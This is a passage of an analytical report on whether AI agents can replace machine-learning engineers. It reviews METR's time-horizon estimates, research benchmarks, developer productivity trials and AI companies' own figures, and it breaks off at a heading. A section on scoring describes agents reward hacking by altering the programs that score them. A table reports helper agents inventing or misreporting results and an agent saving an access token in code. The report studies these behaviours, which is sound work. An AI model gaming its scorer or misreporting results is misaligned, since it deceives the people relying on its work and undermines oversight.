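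Longer tasks help only if METR knows how long they take people. Timing several experts on month-long tasks is slow and expensive, and Cotra says that even in the older set, long tasks were more likely than short ones to have guessed times. Errors in those guesses affect the horizon much more than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's times were all too long or too short by as much as individuals' times typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at the recent pace.

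The reanalysis also found that METR may understate AI's horizons by leaving out failed human attempts, even though a person giving up after ten hours shows that a task is long. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR assumed, and the horizon would have grown faster than METR estimated.

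It is also unclear whether each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, as METR's formula assumes. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the formula's straight line in log₂(t) with a flexible curve, the same one for every model, and it predicted held-out results better. The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks were hardly harder for AI than two-minute ones. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

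This makes some of the growth between GPT-4 and o1 look less impressive, but it doesn't cast doubt on the later growth, since the curve was close to straight above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Extending it is difficult because tasks that take months could also include a range of lengths that is unusually easy or hard for AI.

### How METR's tasks differ from an engineer's work

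METR designs its tasks so that a person who has never seen the project can start at once. Its two-hour tasks are ones a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and an engineer who already knows the code would often be faster. On METR's own code, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. If the same gap applied to month-long projects, an AI would need 2.3 to 4.2 more doublings in task length to do what an experienced employee does in a month. At four months per doubling, that would move the date from May 2027 to between March and October 2028. The gap is probably smaller on long projects, as Lifland expects.

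Automatic scoring leaves out much of what makes research code difficult. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of running the scoring program. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers, partly because its tasks differ from real work in ways METR itself lists. Few of the tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few can be ruined by a single mistake. Training a model has both features. The SmolLM3 team, for example, lost a trillion tokens of training because of one wrong seed. Witkin also considers METR's sample of people too small and unrepresentative to support its estimates of how long the tasks take humans.

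Witkin goes too far in dismissing the measure. An AI that fails a tidy eight-hour task will probably fail a messier version too, so the horizon is a rough upper limit on the length of real tasks it can finish. Success on the tidy task is much weaker evidence that the AI can handle the messier one. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real work only when tasks are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

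METR partly answered the criticism in its November update by including tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither task closely resembles debugging, but designing a test requires deciding what a result would show, as an engineer does when choosing a small run to isolate a fault.

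### How to score an agent that cheats

An agent sometimes gets a passing score without doing the task, for example by altering the program that scores it. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores.

How METR scores runs in which a model cheats can matter more than anything else in the calculation. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on the scoring. The top of this range is about 25 times the bottom, or 4.6 doublings, which is about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. The effect is so large because a very capable model fails few tasks even without cheating, so the position of the curve depends on a small number of long tasks. Counting a few of these as successes instead of failures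 pushes the 50% point far beyond the longest task in the set.

Counting a cheat as a failure gives the lower estimate and is the better choice for judging whether AI could replace an engineer. A company that asks for a comparison of two training methods gains nothing from a program that fakes a good score, and it may lose weeks if it believes the result. The lower estimate can still understate what a model can do, since an agent that cheated might have solved the task properly without the shortcut.

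### Whether any finite horizon is enough

An AI with a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, would still fail more often than not on longer projects, some of which engineers finish. An AI that matched engineers on projects of every length would have an infinite horizon. On this view, no finite horizon amounts to replacement, and each doubling would have to take less time than the one before, because a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite.

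The data so far can't show whether that will happen. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But growth could still speed up later. In METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa points out that this one assumption can move the AI Futures Project's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the matter, and thinks even rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range more.

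The opposing view is that companies can divide a year of engineering into shorter pieces, so an AI needs a horizon only as long as the longest indivisible piece. METR tries to use tasks that can't be divided further. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its example of a genuinely long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem and the next step makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

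SmolLM3 shows why the longest piece of a project is hard to identify. The team found the seed bug in a day, using tests from weeks of earlier work. An agent that can only handle day-long tasks might have found it too, but it would have needed good records of that earlier work.

Reliability matters as much as length. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate shows nothing about dependable work, and that software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years. On the curve worked out above for Mythos, the success rate reaches 99% only when tasks are as short as about ten minutes. The ten-minute figure is an extrapolation, and METR says that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more very short tasks. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, in which case demanding more reliability would delay the replacement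 of engineers but not rule it out.

The reliability a company needs depends on who catches the failures. If engineers check the results, an agent that succeeds half the time can save a lot of work. If the company has dismissed its engineers, the agents must catch the failures themselves, including silent bugs.

For implementation, the argument from dividing the work is the more convincing, because somebody has already chosen the experiment and set its limits. An AI could carry it out with a finite horizon, perhaps weeks on a company's real projects, but its success rate would have to be high enough for it to work without engineers. A horizon of a week on METR's tasks falls well short of that. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. One of the six was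 GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model that had reportedly reached the week-long horizon.

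## Tests on machine-learning research tasks

In the tests closest to an engineer's job, an agent does a machine-learning research task, and a program, an AI judge or a person grades the result. By 2026, agents were doing very well on tests that gave them a score to improve. In the few tests without such a score, they got the experiments running but misjudged the value of the results.

### RE-Bench and the value of extra time

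RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning engineering problems, each with a program that scores the solution. When METR published it in 2024, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts if both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The 32 hours were a total over separate attempts, so the comparison didn't show what one person could do in four working days on a single problem.

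The agents worked faster but ran out of improvements sooner, while the experts started slowly and gained more from each extra hour. Engineering projects last days or weeks, so how fast scores kept rising was a better guide to whether agents could replace engineers than which group led after two hours.

Agents have since come close to the maximum score on the test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* uses METR's run logs to show how often each of 37 models passed the seven tasks. The rate was 9% for the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6, released three months after Opus 4.5.

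These figures record only whether a run passed, whereas the 2024 comparison measured how good each solution was, so the 97% doesn't show whether experts with 32 hours would still do better. The ranking also has some oddities, as one would expect with so few tasks. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 25% of the time, less often than the older GPT-5. Still, once a model passes nearly every time, the test is of little use for measuring its successors.

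### Rebuilding published papers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) set agents the longer task of rebuilding the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The agent gets the paper, some clarifications from its authors and a machine with one graphics processor. It writes all the code, including a script that runs the experiments. It may search the web but not look at the authors' code. The script then runs on a fresh machine, which helps separate real results from numbers the agent typed in.

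An AI judge grades each attempt against a rubric that the team wrote with one of the paper's authors. The rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements in total, grouped into branches and weighted by importance. For example, if a paper has two findings weighted 3 and 1, an agent that earns half the marks for the first and all the marks for the second scores (3 × 50% + 1 × 100%) / 4 = 62.5%.

Some requirements concern whether the code looks right, some whether it ran, and some whether its results match the paper's. An agent built on OpenAI's o1 model scored 43% when the judge graded only the code, but 24% on the full test. Much of the difficulty lay in getting plausible code to produce the right results, which involves debugging.

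For comparison, eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning made three attempts at each of four papers. They could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers that received 48 hours of work, these attempts averaged 41.4%, while o1 averaged 26.6%.

Starace and colleagues estimate that each paper takes an expert at least several days, which may help explain the experts' score of 41%. The researchers did not expect even the original authors' code to score 100%, because such code is often incomplete or has bugs.

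As on RE-Bench, AI led at first and people later overtook it. The o1 agent improved little after the first hour, and people passed it after about a day. Most of the other models often stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve.

In April 2026, Chen and colleagues published AiScientist, a system designed to make better use of long runs. One agent coordinates others that specialise in reading the paper, planning, coding and running experiments. The agents keep their plans, logs and explanations of failures in shared files, so an agent that returns to a problem can see what the others have tried.

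AiScientist, running a model called GLM-5, averaged 33.7% on the 20 papers, at about $12 per paper and with a 24-hour limit. The same model scored 22.6% with a simple agent from the original study, so better organisation added 11 points. Removing the shared files lowered AiScientist's score by 6.4 points. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 29.5% at $33 per paper. A low score can therefore be due as much to the software around a model as to the model itself, and that software can improve quickly.

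AiScientist's 34% isn't comparable with the experts' 41%. The experts' figure comes from the best of three attempts at each of three papers. AiScientist attempted all 20 papers, scoring from 8% to 61%, and its work was graded by a newer AI judge. Using the best of three attempts favours the experts, but their three papers may have been easier or harder than the rest.

### Tasks with a measurable target

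Agents have improved most on tasks where they can measure their own progress. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to make training code run faster. Anthropic reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

An agent in this test can time each version of the code and keep the fastest. The speedup also depends on how slow the original code was. Engineers at AI companies have already spent years speeding up their main training code, so an agent would probably speed it up much less.

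Agents with a score to aim at can now keep improving for much longer than o1 did on PaperBench. On a competition task to detect insults in text, AiScientist ran 74 rounds of experiments in 23 hours without human help. Its validation score rose from 0.903 to 0.982, where 1 is perfect, and 18 of the rounds set a new best. Some of that gain may not carry over to new data, because the best of many attempts on the same validation examples is likely to be partly lucky.

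*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, covers ordinary software instead of research code. An agent must rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code or using the web, but it can run the original on any input and study the output. To pass, its version must produce exactly the same output on every test, including hidden tests, which make up 34% of the total on average.

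Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, which would make the agent about 6 to 49 times as fast. Even the best versions technically failed, because they got one of 2,001 tests wrong.

Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, when the benchmark came out in June 2026, but no model could do the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The models had probably seen some of the original programs in training. Epoch AI doubts that memorisation explains most of the results, because agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild some they had memorised.

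Redwood Research describes even larger projects, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. It also reports seeing agents finish easily checked tasks that would take people months or years.

Newer models have not improved equally at everything. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares models on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, at 166, but on software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

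MirrorCode shows that agents can carry out weeks of programming when they have correct answers to compare with. The agents can get those answers by running the original program on any input, but a new experiment has no original program to run.

### Two unpublished research questions

Agents have beaten human experts on several research tasks with a fixed target, such as training a small language model as quickly as possible. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that such tasks leave out much of research. For example, a researcher has to decide what evidence would settle a question and when to abandon an approach.

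In one test, AI agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who had written each paper reviewed the agent's work on its question. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were not public. The reviewers knew the subjects well because they had spent months on the same questions.

One question was whether a language model's personality could be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's parameters. For the other, the agent had to design an alarm for models like TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data made the model less accurate, but not when the data changed without affecting accuracy.

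Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of AI usage, rented graphics processors and full web access. The goal was a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. On the conference's scale of 1 to 6, the personality paper received a 2 (reject) and the TabPFN paper a 1 (strong reject). Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median probability of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak accept.

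The agents nevertheless completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, set up the machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. The team had to patch one bug in the software that ran the agents, but the agents solved every other technical problem. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

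The table sorts some of the faults by whether they lay in the engineering or in the judgement behind it.

| What went wrong | Kind of fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing | Engineering | The agent fixed it |
| Helper agents invented or misreported results five times | Engineering | The main agent caught every case |
| An agent saved an access token in the project's code | Engineering | The team found it in the logs |
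| An agent wrote its own version of a rival method that had public code | Both | The reviewer asked for a check against the original |
| A trait measure counted words typical of the text used to train that trait | Judgement | The reviewer called it potentially circular |
| Both agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data | Judgement | Both reviewers objected |
| An agent tried a few warning signals and concluded that none could work | Judgement | The reviewer called this "a huge leap" |

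The agent's reimplementation of the rival method matters most to whether AI could replace engineers, because checking such a copy against the public code is part of implementation, even when someone else chose the experiment. If an agent implements an old method badly, the new method looks better than it is, and no error message appears. The TabPFN agent did take this kind of care elsewhere. When a test on a second model seemed to overturn its finding, it checked the statistics and found an error.

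Most of the other serious faults came from giving up too early. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again.

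The AI reviewer identified many of the same weaknesses as the human reviewers, but they were hard to find among its minor complaints. If it can tell good research from bad, AI companies could use its verdicts to train better agents. Kirgis and colleagues could not establish whether it can, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

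The team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software in case the original software had held the agent back. Like Opus 4.8, the new agent ran experiments that were too small and made no original contribution. But it found a real dataset whose contents had shifted, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. It also spent its $3,000 too quickly, running out in just over two days, while the earlier agent had left money unused.

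Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research. But the reviewers' complaints were specific, and even a friendlier reader would probably have rejected the TabPFN paper's main conclusion.

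For implementation alone, the study gives more support to early replacement than the two rejections suggest, because a researcher who chose better data and stopped the agents from giving up would have avoided many of the faults. The study is weaker evidence that the agents' code was correct. The team read the code and logs for signs of cheating and found nothing significant, but that kind of reading could easily miss a silent bug.

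### Whether agents find silent faults

To find a silent bug, an engineer must first notice that something is wrong and then work out why. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes SilentTrain Bench, which tests the second step. An agent receives the code for a training project with one silent bug. In one example, a pass through the training data finishes without processing any of it. The agent must reproduce the bug, repair it and run a check. A hidden test then tries out the repaired code, so a convincing explanation without a working repair does not pass.

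Even a perfect score would not show that agents can take over debugging, because the agent is told from the start that there is a bug. The SmolLM3 team took longer to notice the seed bug than to find its cause.

*PROBE* (2026), which covers general software, has agents search for bugs without such a hint. It uses 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 projects later fixed. The agents tended to report the same bugs as one another, but not the ones the maintainers fixed. Some of their findings may be real bugs that nobody has fixed yet, so this doesn't prove the agents wrong. The overlap between agents is still a problem for a company that wants to replace human checkers, since a second agent may miss the same bugs as the first.

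*The More You Automate, the Less You See* tested whether a language model could detect faults in research done by AI systems. Given only the finished paper, the model was right about data leakage 45.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 80% of the time, catching 83% of the leaks but wrongly flagging 22% of the clean projects.

That many false alarms would create a lot of work. If a company ran 1,000 experiments and 50 of them had leaks, the checker would flag about 42 of the 50, along with 209 clean experiments. Somebody would have to look through all 251, and about eight leaks would still get through. The test dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better, but a checker would have to be much more accurate than this before a company could dispense with people.

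Agents have also spotted faults that people had missed. The operator of a research system described in *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that its agents found several mistakes in the operator's own materials. One was a checking program that crashed because somebody had left placeholders in it. Another, a pair of benchmark files with identical contents, would not have produced an error. Such examples show that agents sometimes notice silent faults, but we can't tell how often without a count of the ones they missed.

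### What the scores leave out

Some test scores are too high because the answers leaked. SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, gives agents real bug reports from open-source projects and tests their repairs. The project files supplied to the agents included later versions of the code, with the bug already fixed. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, had the same leak. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), blocking it turned 186 of one model's passes into failures, while only 15 failures became passes.

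The graders can also be wrong. OpenAI's 2026 audits found faulty graders in both SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified, even though people had screened the Verified tasks for unfair tests. A grader that is too strict rejects correct repairs and makes agents look worse than they are, while one that is too lenient accepts repairs that behave differently from the real fix. PaperBench's AI judge agreed with human graders on about 83% of requirements. At an average of 416 requirements per paper, it would get about 70 wrong, although some of the errors would cancel out.

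Researchers often find such flaws only when agents become good enough to run into them. By then, scores are close to the maximum, and researchers usually replace the test with a harder one, which *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls "retire-and-replace". Each replacement makes progress harder to track over several years, because the old and new scores are not comparable.

Most tests also supply clearer instructions than an engineer gets. PaperBench agents have a finished paper that describes experiments known to work, along with the authors' answers to questions the paper leaves open. Poor results therefore point to a fault in the agent's code, whereas an engineer testing a new idea may get poor results because the idea is wrong.

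The projects are also small. PaperBench agents start with no code. Gotree's 16,000 lines are about 3% of the 500,000 that Lifland and Jurkovic used to define a large codebase. Both PaperBench and AiScientist gave the agent a single graphics processor, and the personality experiment used three at a time for its larger tests. Some faults, such as the SmolLM3 seed bug, occur only when a team splits one model across several graphics processors.

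## Trials that measure how much AI speeds up developers

Tests of agents working alone don't measure how much AI speeds people up. Researchers have measured this by randomly assigning developers to work with or without AI, and by tracking developers' output before and after they start using it. In the best-known randomised trial, which used models from early 2025, AI slowed developers down. Most later evidence points to a speed-up, but its size is uncertain.

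### The slowdown of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, in which 16 developers earned $150 an hour working on open-source projects they knew well. On average, the developers had five years' experience on their project, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

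Assigning AI use at random matters because developers normally choose when to use it. If they used it mainly on easy tasks, the tasks done with AI would take less time even if AI didn't help.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate is adjusted for that.

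The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. On a task that takes two hours without AI, they would have expected to finish in 91 minutes, taken 143 and thought they had taken 96. Experts in machine learning and economics were even further off, predicting cuts of 38% and 39%. The developers were fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specific to the effect of AI.

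Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about when AI would help, they knew their projects so well that it could add little, the projects were large and complicated, the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, and its code was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept. Inexperience with the tools is a less convincing explanation, because the 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed by a similar amount.

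Several of these explanations would also apply to an engineer working on an AI company's main training code, which is large and has a lot of undocumented history. They apply less to a small experiment written from scratch, where Becker and colleagues thought a substantial speed-up was quite possible. The AI's reliability has probably changed most since the trial, given that agents can now finish much longer tasks.

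### Why the follow-up broke down

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

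METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how large the speed-up is, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join. Others took part but held tasks back, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they did this. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

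A trial underestimates how much time AI saves if developers keep out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and the other two take one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, it compares 80 hours with 72 and measures a saving of only 10%. A trial also underestimates the saving if the keenest users of AI don't take part.

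Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest of these tasks, work without AI would look faster than it is. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up.

That conclusion assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up, and in the first trial they were wrong about its overall effect. They might dread doing a task by hand because it is tedious rather than slow. But it would be hard to mistake two hours for 20, so METR is probably right about the direction of the bias.

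Agents have also made it harder to measure how long a task takes. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. If the agent runs for an hour and the developer spends 10 minutes on instructions and checking, the first task could be counted as taking 10 minutes or 70.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the follow-up more confidently, saying the data suggest that newer models "cause material acceleration". METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, or trials in which everyone is given the same task. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

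### What developers produce at work

Observational studies avoid the problem of refusals because nobody has to give up AI. But developers who adopt AI early may differ from those who don't, and other things at work may change at the same time.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling output per engineer within a year. The study counted pull requests, which are proposals to merge code changes into a project. The average developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

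AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI when they compared developers who had started using it with co-workers in the same month. Comparing users only with people who had not yet started gave average gains of about 14% with one method and 18% with another, and the 18% estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues argue that these two methods understate a gain that grows with practice. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and roughly doubled after nine months, although the models also improved during that time.

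The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which is evidence that people didn't meet the public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This fits METR's finding that AI helped least in large, mature projects, so the two studies' findings conflict less than their headline numbers do.

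The extra code strained reviewers. Pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Developers undid changes no more often than before, which is mildly reassuring for ordinary software. It would be less reassuring for research code, because nobody undoes a change with a silent bug until someone notices the bug.

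In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many current developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. They measured output at several stages, from lines of code through commits (saved sets of related changes) to releases (finished versions that developers publish). The table shows the estimated effects of using autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work independently.

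| What the study counts | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, measuring use of new apps by downloads or the number of ratings. The number of new apps rose, sharply in two of the marketplaces, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may be slow to find them.

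These figures may be somewhat high. Earlier field experiments put the gain from autocomplete at about 26%, while this method gives about 40%. But the results depend far more on what is counted than on any plausible error of that kind. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' code contributions by only 3.6%.

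### How far to discount a reported speed-up

In METR's first trial, developers felt 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it but were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. This may be partly because AI makes work less tiring. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, and screen recordings showed developers spending less of their time writing code and more prompting, waiting and reviewing.

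Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some tasks quick enough to be worth doing when they weren't before. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may add little to the project.

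If respondents overestimated their speed as much as the developers in the trial, a reported threefold speed-up would be about twofold. This correction is rough because it comes from 16 people using much older tools, and nobody has measured how much users of current agents overestimate. But there are signs that people still do. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR could also inspect public work by two of the seven respondents who gave at least two answers of tenfold or more, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

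The sample may also include too many enthusiasts, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Similar doubts apply to the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff estimated for themselves. Someone betting on when AI will replace engineers should give more weight to a measured 1.5-fold gain than to a self-reported threefold gain.

### Trials on machine-learning research code

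Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial in which engineers write and debug new machine-learning experiments with and without AI. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on delegating research to AI agents, notes the same gap and uses figures from ordinary programming and customer support instead.

The most relevant trial is a small one in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. Five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning and social-science papers from the original code and data, using agents for some papers but not others. They were about twice as fast with agents. The true gain was probably larger, because a three-hour limit cut off a fifth of the sessions without agents and none of the sessions with them.

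Reproducing a paper involves some of the debugging an engineer does, such as getting old code to run on a new machine. But the code already exists and the published results show what it should produce, so the trial can't measure how much agents help with silent bugs in new experiments.

There are hints that checking could become the hard part of producing research code too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source AI projects, in which AI had detectably helped to write 17% of pull requests by the end of the period. People usually reviewed these less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users of AI caused it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a user study of coding agents, found that people worked more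 productively with agents but understood the resulting code less well, which made it harder for them to build on.

### Why a speed-up isn't replacement

These trials compare people working with AI to people working without it. None tests AI working alone, so even a very large speed-up would not show that a company could do without its engineers. At the company studied by He and colleagues, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026. But total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 and pull requests per developer about twofold, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting code. Some of them may have been managers who had returned to programming.

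A small speed-up doesn't show that replacement is far away, either. The best agent working alone got every task right on a benchmark of reproduction tasks similar to those in the small trial, yet people with agents in that trial were only about twice as fast. People are still needed partly because agents can't reliably tell when they have failed. In repeated runs on the benchmark, five agents succeeded 93% of the time, but their stated confidence averaged 32% and was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. A person would therefore have to check every answer to find the 7% that are wrong.

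Demirer and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain how checking limits the gain. Each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with effort at that stage, and AI's work counts only if a person reviews it. They estimate that extra output from one stage is a poor substitute for human effort at the next, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

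[θA⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

Here θ is the percentage by which output at the next stage rises when the earlier stage produces 1% more. For example, if θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. In practice the gain could be larger, because developers who spend less time writing can spend more time reviewing.

Once AI's work at a stage no longer needs review, the limit disappears there and, in the model, that stage no longer needs a person. The measured speed-up could therefore stay modest for years, then rise abruptly when companies trust agents to check their own work. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), automation could similarly shift people towards checking that experiments have been designed and run correctly. Anyone betting on replacement can learn more from how much of that checking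 companies still need people to do than from how fast their engineers work.

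## What AI companies report about their own research code

AI companies publish a growing amount of data on how their own staff use AI. The data cover real research code, including large private projects that no public test could reproduce. But the companies choose what to count and what to release, and outsiders can check very little of it. A company that sells AI gains from looking highly automated, so its figures on how often agents fail are more credible than those on how much they produce.

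### Shares of code written by AI

Several companies report what share of their new code AI writes. Google has reported 25%, then 50%, then 75%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a share above 80% for May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts merged code, meaning code accepted into its projects.

These shares don't show how many engineers a company needs, because they rise when AI adds code as well as when people write less. Suppose a company's engineers always write 100,000 lines a month by hand. If AI's output grows from 33,000 lines a month to 300,000, its share rises from about 25% to 75%. The share would rise by the same amount if the total stayed at 100,000 lines and the engineers' part fell from 75,000 to 25,000. Demirer and colleagues found that lines of code grew far more than releases on GitHub, which suggests that much of the AI-written code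 is extra.

The share of lines written by AI also weights every line equally, so the few lines that fixed SmolLM3's seed bug would count for less than a long script that draws charts. Google's figure covers the whole company, and most of Google's code has little to do with AI research.

OpenAI measures how much code its contributors produce. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that code per active contributor has risen several-fold from pre-2025 levels. OpenAI cautions that such numbers are easier to collect than to interpret.

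The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as the amount of code has grown. Anthropic describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the overall gain. AI could therefore write every line and the company would still need people to specify and check the work. This makes a high share of AI-written code weak evidence of how close replacement is, although a low share would be good evidence that it is far away.

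### The work that Claude leads

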